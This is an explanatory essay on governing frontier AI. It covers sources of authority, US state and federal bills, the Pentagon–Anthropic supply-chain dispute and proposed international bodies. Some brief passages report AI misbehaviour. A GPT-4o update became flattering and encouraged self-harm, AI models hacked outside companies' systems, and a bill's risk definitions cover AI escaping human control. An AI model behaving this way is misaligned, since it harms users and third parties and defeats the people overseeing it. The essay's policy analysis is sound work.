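# Institutional models for governing advanced AI: sources of authority, centralisation and territorial reach

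## What is authority over AI, and where can it come from?

Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and their successors. Governing it means deciding whether and how people build such systems, who may use them and for what, and who can order a halt. Lawyers, political scientists, AI researchers and company executives have proposed many institutions to do this, and they disagree most over who should have the final say. Some would give it to national governments or international bodies. Others would leave it with the companies that build the systems, or give it to projects jointly owned by several countries, open-source communities or civil society groups. Legal scholar Simon Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes the situation in October 2026, when states kept strong powers over markets, chips and firms,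 while a few private companies decided what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it.

### What there is to govern

Developers make a frontier model in stages, and each stage gives a would-be governor something different to control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, describes these stages. Workers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, developers process that data on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so anyone who controls the supply of computing power has some control over this stage. In post-training, they refine the model with examples and feedback, which takes less computing power but a lot of labour. The result is a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Engineers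 then add filters, a chat interface and other software, and the developer releases the system or uses it in-house. By early 2026, building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which helps explain why rules on training would apply to so few organisations.

Control over how a model is used depends on who holds its weights. Users of a hosted model send requests to the provider's servers and never receive the weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the host can monitor use, limit its rate, spot anomalies, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer has none of these controls over the downloaded copies. Whoever holds a copy can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on, all without the developer knowing.

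*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, OpenAI could have stopped offering the file but could not reliably have stopped people using copies they already had.

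Some options fall in between, such as giving access only to approved researchers or widening a release step by step. The loss of control is a large part of what people like about open weights, because they can run a model privately, adapt it to a neglected language, audit it without asking permission and depend less on a handful of suppliers. But it also means that a regulator can veto the weights themselves only before they are released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that after an open release, the main remaining means of control lie with the platforms that distribute models and the organisations that deploy them.

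Hosting does not settle every dispute about use either. Suppose an AI system acting for a business can commit the business to a contract or change its live software. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) examines whether final authority over such an action belongs to the company that provides the model or to the business that deployed it.

### Power, authority and legitimacy

Football relies on a referee, rather than the players, to call fouls. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for outside checks on AI companies. The example also helps distinguish power, authority and legitimacy.

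Authority is a recognised right to decide for others. A football referee has this right, so a player who is sent off leaves the pitch, even though the referee could hardly force him to. A spectator who runs onto the pitch and sits on the ball has the power to stop the match until the stewards arrive, but no authority to do so. Authority can also exist without legitimacy, the quality that gives those governed good reason to accept it. If a club secretly bribed the referee, players would still obey a red card, but the referee's authority would no longer be legitimate.

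The bribed referee still has what philosophers call *de facto* authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a state has this when it keeps order and people generally obey because many of them think it has the right to rule. Whether it actually has that right is a further question. Thomas Hobbes thought protecting its subjects was enough to give a sovereign that right, but most later theorists have required more. Social scientists often use the word "legitimate" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that they follow Max Weber in calling a regime legitimate if its people have faith in it. That definition helps predict who will obey, but it would also count the bribed referee as legitimate. "Good reason to accept" is therefore the safer sense when the aim is to judge institutions and not only to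 forecast how long they will last.

### Where authority comes from

*Who governs the globe?* (Avant, Finnemore and Sell, 2010) argues that international organisations, corporations, professional associations and advocacy groups govern as well as states, although international relations scholars had long assumed that states did the governing. It attributes people's compliance with these governors to deference, which means they may follow a decision they think is wrong because of who made it. Desentis's summary of the chapter, also titled *Who governs the globe?* (2019), lists five grounds on which a governor can win deference.

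Institutional authority comes from holding office in an established organisation, such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Delegated authority is given by a higher authority, which can withdraw it. The European Union's AI Act involves both, because legislators used the authority of their office to pass it and delegated powers under it to an AI Office. Expert authority rests on specialised knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is not binding, but governments read it because its writers know the subject. Principled authority belongs to those who stand for values that others share. Pope Leo XIV drew on it in May 2026 when he devoted an encyclical to AI. Capacity-based authority belongs to those who seem able to get the job done, which is much of the reason officials listen to frontier AI companies.

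Ownership is a sixth source of authority, one that is not on Avant, Finnemore and Sell's list. Owners decide what happens to their chips, data centres and weights. A shareholder who votes out a board need not be expert, principled or competent, and holds no public office. Ownership deserves separate treatment from institutional authority, even though property and company law create the owner's powers, because private firms hold so much of frontier AI and any jointly owned project would have to rest on it. Its weakness is that it confers a right only over a thing, while a model affects millions of people who never agreed that its owner should decide for them.

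Pinto (2013), reviewing the book, objected that the sources of authority Avant, Finnemore and Sell list are really sources of influence, with much less reach than the authority of states. The objection has force against expert and principled authority. Philosophers separate theoretical authority, which gives people a reason to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them a reason to act. A doctor's diagnosis is the standard example of the first, and a speed limit is an example of the second. An AI evaluator's warning is like the diagnosis. It binds a developer only if someone with authority from office or ownership has already agreed, in a statute or a contract, to act on it. That can happen gradually. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision began as an agreement among the supervised banks, and legislators made it binding only later.

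Most governors combine several sources of authority. The IMF recruits economists from leading universities and so adds expertise to the authority of its office. These sources can also conflict. The United Nations, for example, is meant to promote both peace and human rights, but protecting people sometimes takes armed force. Governors have to convince people that they are acting consistently with the basis of their authority, according to an interview about the book in UCI News (2011). A scientific panel that softened its findings to please the governments that nominated its members would weaken the scientific credibility its authority depends on.

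Avant, Finnemore and Sell warn that an institution known for competence can end up with tasks it isn't equipped to do. In the 1990s, for example, the IMF seemed better than the World Bank at assessing trade policy, and member states gave it work that had been the Bank's. The warning also applies to AI companies, whose skill at building models is little evidence that they are fit to set rules for the people those models affect.

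### Legitimacy by procedure and by results

Political authority can be defended by its procedures or by the quality of its decisions. Procedural defences depend on whether the governed had a say, heard reasons and could appeal. John Locke's demand for consent is the classic version, and it is hard to meet because few people have ever consented to the state they live in.

The best-known argument from results comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In his view, a person has authority over you if you are likely to act better on the reasons you already have by following that person's directives than by working things out for yourself. For example, a small hospital has good reason to avoid dangerous software but no means of testing a frontier model, so it does better to obey a competent testing body if one exists. Much of the case for technical regulators of AI relies on this kind of argument.

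Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, want scholars to judge arrangements by both their procedures and their results. Both matter because a fair vote can approve something disastrous, and a wise panel that nobody elected gives everyone else no say in what counts as a good result. Results are especially hard to rely on with advanced AI because the evidence tends to arrive after the decision, and some decisions, such as an open-weight release, cannot be reversed. Authority over advanced AI therefore has to rest more on procedure.

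Good internal procedure doesn't obviously give a company authority over AI. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) separates legitimacy from alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right objectives safely. Even if a system is perfectly aligned, we can still ask what gave someone the right to choose its objectives. His example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. The board can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it cannot justify Meta's having such power over public speech. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in Weber's sense, as public belief that power is held rightfully, so he is partly predicting that firms will face resistance if they rule without authorisation, even if they rule well.

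### Centralisation and territorial reach

Centralisation depends on both how few actors hold the final say and how many functions one body combines. Tallberg and colleagues call governance centralised when a single authoritative institution is at its centre, as the World Trade Organization is in trade. In 2023 they judged the global governance of AI to be strongly decentralised, and Chesterman still found it fragmented and overlapping in October 2026. Polycentric governance is a system with several overlapping centres of decision, none of them supreme over all the others.

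The number of institutions can be a misleading measure of how centralised authority is. A council of thirty governments that must all agree is one institution, but it has thirty veto points, meaning actors that can each block a decision alone. Centralisation also depends on the level being considered. The EU's AI Office centralises a good deal of authority within Europe, but it is one office among many in the world.

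Rosenbacke and colleagues separate three functions: the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. They find that different groups hold these functions, with no structure connecting them. Companies build AI and make the decisions, independent evaluators can examine it and warn, and governments can regulate it, but only inside their borders. A government that ran its own AI project, tested its own models and had sole power to halt the work would hold all three functions, which would be close to the most centralised arrangement possible.

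Territorial reach covers the places, people and copies of a model to which a body's rules apply and on which it can enforce them. A body often has the right to make rules for someone or the ability to enforce them, but not both. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) describes how global firms follow European digital rules even in countries where those rules have no legal force, and attributes this to cost. Meta earns roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe, and in May 2023 European regulators fined it €1.2 billion for unlawful transfers of data. The EU thus shapes conduct in places where it has no right to command, and Mei and Broyde object to reading the firms' compliance as consent. Conversely, a firm in Lyon that runs a modified open-weight model on its own machines is within the EU's jurisdiction, but regulators may never learn that the copy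 exists.

### Six models and four questions

Most overviews of AI governance classify institutions by function, such as inspection, research or assessing evidence. The popular templates that Chesterman names fit this scheme: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the physics laboratory CERN and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Matthijs Maas's literature review *Advanced AI Governance* is broader, covering the key actors, the levers available to each and proposed policies. Such overviews are more useful for understanding what an institution would do than why anyone should obey it, because the same inspection can rest on a treaty, a licence or a private contract.

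Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, comes closer. He places arrangements along five dimensions, which do not include territorial reach: centralised or decentralised, robust or minimal in monitoring and enforcement, adaptive or enduring, privately led or under shared control, and broad or targeted in the social effects they address. He ties the choice between private leadership and shared control to ownership, by which he means who is best placed to lead. He warns that the dimensions are not independent, so he describes four existing regimes, for aviation, climate change, organic food and open-source software, that combine them in different ways.

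Sorting by who has the final say gives six models. They are ideal types, simplified pure forms that real arrangements mix.

- In the state model, a national government has the final say, through law, licences, orders or a project of its own.
- In the supranational model, a body that several states have set up has the final say on some matters. It is intergovernmental if each member must consent, and supranational in the strict sense if it can bind them.
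- In the corporate model, the company that develops the system decides, within whatever law applies.
- In the joint project model, investors or governments from several countries own and steer one developer, or a few, together.
- In the commons model, a community that produces and uses a shared resource sets and enforces the rules for it, which takes more than leaving the resource open to all comers.
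- In the civil society model, groups that are neither government nor business act as watchdogs, evaluators, litigants or representatives of the public.

A single arrangement can mix several sources of authority. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, committed it to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. The evaluators bring expertise, the company, which owns the models, grants them access, and governments can change the law under which both operate. Finding where authority lies in this case, or in any of the six models, requires asking who decides, by what right, over whom and with what means.

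## What can a national government command?

In the state model, authority over advanced AI starts with a constitution, which gives a legislature the right to make law. The legislature delegates part of that right to a minister or an agency, and the agency can then give a company an order. If the company ignores the order, a court can fine it, and the state can enforce the judgment by seizing property or making arrests. The same system also restrains the government, because a company can argue in court that an official acted without statutory authority or broke the constitution.

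What a government can command depends largely on what its legislature has authorised. In early December 2026 the United States, home to most of the leading developers, still had no federal statute written for frontier models. Federal officials relied on requests and on older powers over exports and government purchasing, while several states had passed their own laws.

### From requests to takeover

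The weakest instrument is a voluntary standard. In September 2026, after AI models had hacked outside companies' systems, six developers signed a White House pledge to tighten their internal controls and bring in independent auditors. President Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The pledge had no deadlines until December, when a White House task force agreed some with the companies. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company should have hired an external auditor, formed a team to monitor model safety and announced a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027. The commitments apply only to companies that signed,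 and refusal carries no legal penalty. Each company hires its own auditor, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Refusing a government's request can still harm a company if the government has other powers it can use. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up classified tests under the National Security Agency and a government review before release, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes as voluntary in form. The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which ended public access to them. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, and it released the model widely only after the administration agreed in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created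 a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The Center is a left-leaning policy institute and a critic of the administration, but OpenAI's own announcement confirms the request. The Center plausibly infers that OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic.

Disclosure duties leave the release decision with the developer but require it to publish its reasoning. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish a document on how they assess and reduce risks and how they secure their models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on developers above a revenue threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both state laws count a risk as catastrophic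 only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident. A model that contributed to many small harms could therefore fall outside the definition, however large the total harm. The state attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, but in California the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer. The published promises may matter more than the penalty, since employees, customers and courts can compare them with what the company does.

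Under mandatory testing, someone other than the developer judges the model. A Senate bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give this job to the Department of Energy. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and companies that refused to take part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would instead use private testers, called independent verification organisations. According to Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer would have to retain a verifier if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, and a developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation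 per day.

A developer under a testing duty can release its model unless someone steps in, whereas one that needs a licence must wait for the licensing agency's approval. An understaffed or undecided agency therefore delays the release. The licence requirement applies when a developer plans to release a model, and a company that refuses to apply cannot lawfully market it.

Emergency orders address dangers that appear after or despite the ordinary checks. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon,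 serious crime by an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. A developer that disobeyed an order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

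An order to stop an AI system is useless if the company can't carry it out. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would therefore require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Such a switch would work on a hosted model but not on downloaded copies of an open-weight one.

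Procurement power lets a government, like any buyer, take its business elsewhere, but US law also lets the government exclude a supplier as a security risk. According to an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, one statute covers Defense Department contracts and another potentially covers all federal contracts. Both let officials restrict the supplier's role in other contractors' supply chains, so a company that refuses the government's terms may also lose private customers.

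The strongest step a national government can take is to take over AI development. The 2025 Senate bill would require a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the danger of superintelligence, points out that nationalisation is among the options for controlling such systems. Congress would still have to authorise the takeover, and the constitution would require the government to compensate the owners. The government would then have the model weights and the data centres, but the researchers who knew how to build the next model could resign. A national government could also start its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do.

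### Three bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
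|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Federal control before release | No binding safety standards | Approval required | Models must meet government standards |
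| Power over the pace of development | None | None | Can limit growth in capabilities or in the inputs to development |

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the administration's existing practice into law. That would be a real change even if officials approved and refused the same models as before, because Congress would have granted their power and could take it away.

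The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into a company. Government evaluators would test models before developers used them internally and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require developers to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems improve their successors without people directing the work. A release licence would come too late to control such research, because a company could do it entirely in-house. The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

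The bills have changed most on the role of the states. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Under the current bills, developers would face several sets of rules, but a weak federal regulator could not stop a state from acting.

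Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so for any of these bills to become law, either Trump would have to change his mind or far more Republicans would have to support it than the one who sponsored the SAFE AI Act.

### China, Britain and twenty middle powers

China already requires approval for many public AI services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They require a company offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can withhold registration, so in practice filing works much like applying for a licence. A provider that skips it risks an order to suspend the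 service. The requirement applies when a service launches publicly, regardless of the computing power behind its model, and the measures exempt research and development that the public cannot use. Because services must also uphold "core socialist values", registration is better evidence that a chatbot is politically acceptable than that its model couldn't help someone build a weapon.

The United Kingdom has done more to test frontier AI models than to regulate them. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, examines these models with their developers' cooperation and cannot block their release. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

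Britain is fairly typical of countries outside the two AI superpowers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers nineteen such places, from France, Japan and India to Kenya, Nigeria and Peru, plus the European Union. A jurisdiction counted as a "middle power" if no developer headquartered there had trained a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. France and Canada qualified because outside estimates put their best-known developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, below that threshold. The researchers also chose jurisdictions for regional spread and for languages they could read.

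Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources in each jurisdiction, using only primary texts such as statutes, draft laws and strategies. AI tools helped extract much of the material. The team recorded provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting or monitoring dangerous uses and capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing on one of these topics, they recorded the absence as a finding, to distinguish countries without a rule from countries nobody had checked. An outside expert then reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

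Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four matters, eleven covered all four, and only five had more than one provision on each. Only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions covered what people do with a system almost four times as often as what a system can do, so authorities can usually act only after someone misuses a system. Almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

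A section of a national strategy and a section of a criminal code each count as one provision, so these counts are a better measure of how much governments have written than of how much they can enforce. Schwab and colleagues also left out defence and national security, where many rules are secret. This omission matters because the hardest test so far of a state's power over an AI company came from a defence ministry.

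### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Early in 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk. At a later hearing, Anthropic's lawyer told the judges that the government typically reserves this label for companies from countries it sees as adversaries.

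The department made two designations, one under each procurement statute. Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that the designations were being challenged in separate courts. A federal judge in California heard the challenge to the designation under section 3252, which is limited to defence contracts. The challenge to the designation under section 4713, the broader statute, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

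The California judge suspended the section 3252 designation in March and ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. The appeals court, however, refused in April to pause the section 4713 designation, even though it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). It upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

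The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different decisions. The government told the appeals court that the August ruling did not help Anthropic because the two designations were "distinct agency actions" (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). Another reason is that the California ruling depended on the government's motive, while the appeals court's depended on whether there was a risk. Both rulings could be right about the facts, since an official can want to punish a company that also poses a risk.

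The difference in statutes doesn't explain everything. Anthropic made constitutional arguments in Washington too, as the Yale Journal on Regulation noted after the hearing there. The judges asked whether the "black box" nature of Anthropic's systems justified the designation, and whether the government could have ended the relationship by milder means. Anthropic's lawyer said it could have. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports the lawyer's argument that a government that dislikes a model can choose not to buy it.

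Domestic law limits the state here, but unevenly. Neither designation ordered Anthropic to change its model, and a court struck one of them down. But the broader designation had been in force for more than six months before the appeals court ruled on it, which is a long time for a company to wait for customers to return. The government could also use reasoning similar to the majority's against any AI supplier it distrusted, because every company that hosts a model can alter it.

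### Mandate, enforcement and the objections

The main argument for the state model is that only states have both a public mandate and the means of enforcement. Independent evaluators can only warn, and a company has neither a public mandate nor the right to stop a competitor.

But a national government can also have the power to enforce rules without a clear mandate to make them. In June 2026 the executive branch controlled the release of new models before Congress had decided whether it should. The president had some mandate from being elected, but no legislature had debated the standards, and the administration did not publish its framework. The argument is therefore much stronger for a regulator acting under a statute than for a president making requests that companies are afraid to refuse.

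Capture is the risk that a regulator comes to serve a private interest. The most obvious such interest is the industry's, especially where developers hire the people who check them. To guard against this, the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry. Verifiers could also lose their licences if models they had verified were inadequately protected, unless they had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored them. These rules would help, but verifiers would still depend on a handful of very large clients for work. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not need to please a client.

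But they would answer to politicians, who can also capture a regulator. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but secret approvals would make it hard to detect. The best safeguard is to make officials give reasons that others can test. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would need written findings and would expire. It would go to Congress, and to a court if the developer challenged it. The bill would also have barred federal officials from using any other power to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

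Governments also lack expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement for CAISI to clear models before release would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Supporters of private verifiers reply that extra staff would not be enough, because adequate tests don't exist yet. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article, argues that licensing verifiers would draw money and talent into inventing those tests. The Institute suggests instead that, with only about five frontier developers to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry.

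The Institute's point seems stronger for the next few years, when there will be few models to test and plenty of reason to distrust testers whom developers pay. The July FRONTIER Act would have verifiers judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That requires a political judgement, such as how many expected deaths a medical breakthrough is worth, which better tests and expertise can't settle. The bill would give much of that judgement to a private firm.

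Acting quickly enough is a serious problem for legislatures. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest weakness. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that progress in AI had already made the recommendations of an earlier congressional task force obsolete. The usual answer is to delegate to an agency, which can update rules faster than Congress can, but this works only if Congress delegates enough authority. The July FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the rules would not cover those models until Congress acted again.

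National governments can act quickly once they have the power. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost immediately, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two models off the market just ten days after the president's order. Fast action by officials is easier to justify when the legislature has already set the grounds, time limits and appeals process.

Domestic reform cannot give a state a mandate from people abroad. If the US government approves a model that later helps someone attack a hospital in Nairobi, the patients had no vote and probably have no right to challenge the approval. Kenya can make its own rules, and Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. But middle powers have to govern models built by foreign companies that they cannot license or tax.

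Defenders of the state model can reply that strict rules in the developer's home country also protect foreigners from some risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control, because a model that is too dangerous for Americans is usually too dangerous for Kenyans. This reasoning fails when the home country's interests diverge from those of foreigners, such as when its government decides which countries get a new model first or what surveillance its intelligence agencies may carry out abroad. Anthropic's red line on mass surveillance, which it went to court over, covered only Americans.

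## What authority can governments give to international bodies?

Under the supranational model, Kenya and the United States could belong to a body that makes rules for both of them. All of its authority comes from its members, who usually grant it by treaty, and most treaties let them leave.

States can give authority to an international body by delegating it or by pooling it. Delegation means handing a task to the body, whose staff then carry it out without asking the members each time. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, delegate the checking of nuclear sites to its inspectors. Pooling means making decisions together by a vote that any member can lose. EU governments pool authority when they pass a law by qualified majority, which requires the support of 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Governments that voted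 against the law must still apply it.

An international body can have plenty of delegated authority but too little pooled authority, or the reverse. Members of the World Trade Organization delegated trade disputes to judges, but each member kept a veto over the judges' appointment. The United States repeatedly blocked appointments, and since December 2019 the organisation's appeals body has had too few judges to hear a case. UN members have pooled a great deal of authority in the Security Council, whose resolutions can bind them all. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block a resolution, and nearly all the leading AI developers are in China or the United States.

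### From talking to commanding

A forum places the fewest obligations on its members. Governments meet, exchange views and may sign a declaration that they can later ignore. The United States and China were among the 29 signatories of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, according to Out-Law News' *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*. The declaration was easy to sign because it created no enforceable duties.

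Governments that set up a scientific panel give it the job of establishing what experts know, but keep every decision for themselves. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) propose a similar Commission on Frontier AI, but acknowledge difficulties. There was little research on the risks of advanced AI, whereas the latest climate assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Governments would also be tempted to pressure the experts. To limit this, IPCC officials and scientists approve key documents line by line, and any change must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. This process gives the documents political weight but takes time, and Ho and colleagues suspect that a less formal panel might keep up with AI better.

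A standard-setter writes rules that national governments then choose whether to adopt. It can have a lot of influence if countries that ignore the rules face consequences. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has no police, but states refuse to let in flights from places that lack its certification. Many countries that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force still follow its rules against money laundering. Ho and colleagues suggest an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards and help states apply them, perhaps with access to AI technology or computing power as the reward for joining. Its hardest task would be keeping the standards current. Models at the frontier one year are outdated and widely available the next, so a standard that took three years to negotiate could easily regulate the wrong systems.

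Members of an inspectorate let outsiders check their compliance. In the mildest version, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force go further and review whether a country has adopted the right rules, and sometimes whether it enforces them. The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. More intrusive checks are harder to agree on, partly because governments fear that rivals will cheat in secret and partly because inspectors could pass on what they see.

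Under the strongest form of authority, members must obey the body's decisions even when they disagree. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) collects several proposals of this kind. Chowdhury's proposal would let a global body halt the use of a generative AI model. Nindler's would create an enforcement agency backed, in extreme cases, by the Security Council's power to authorise force. Turchin and co-authors describe their control agency as "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI". No government has come close to offering an international body the powers these proposals describe.

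### Four models and seven

Besides the Commission and the Governance Organization, Ho and colleagues describe two models that would supply technology or research instead of rules. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies, would buy or develop advanced AI for countries that the market serves badly, much as Gavi does with vaccines. An AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN, would bring researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. The Collaborative could spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones, and the Safety Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that have the most capable models. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they knew the technology well, but their employers would be among the first companies affected by a Governance Organization's standards.

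Maas and Villalobos reviewed forty-nine proposals for new international AI institutions and sorted them into seven models by function.

| Model | What it would do | Precedents | Main criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Establish what experts know about AI | IPCC | Too little settled science; companies restrict access to data |
| Political consensus and norms | Help states agree on a response | Climate conferences, G7, G20 | Weak compromises that bind nobody |
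| Coordination of policy | Align national rules and help states apply them | ICAO, Financial Action Task Force | Slow to update; states may see little reason to join |
| Enforcement | Stop dangerous development or spread | IAEA, arms control treaties | AI is unlike nuclear material; could entrench today's leading companies |
| Emergency response | Warn of accidents and coordinate the reaction | Financial Stability Board | May act too late |
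| Joint research | Pool money and talent | CERN, the International Space Station | Diverts researchers; models may leak |
| Distribution of benefits | Share technology with those who lack it | Gavi, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | May spread dangerous technology; poorer countries may take part only on the surface |

A body's function doesn't settle how much authority it needs. An emergency body, for example, might only pass on warnings, as governments agreed in 1986 to do for nuclear accidents. But the emergency body that Bremmer and Suleyman propose, the Geotechnology Stability Board, could also censor uploads of highly dangerous AI models.

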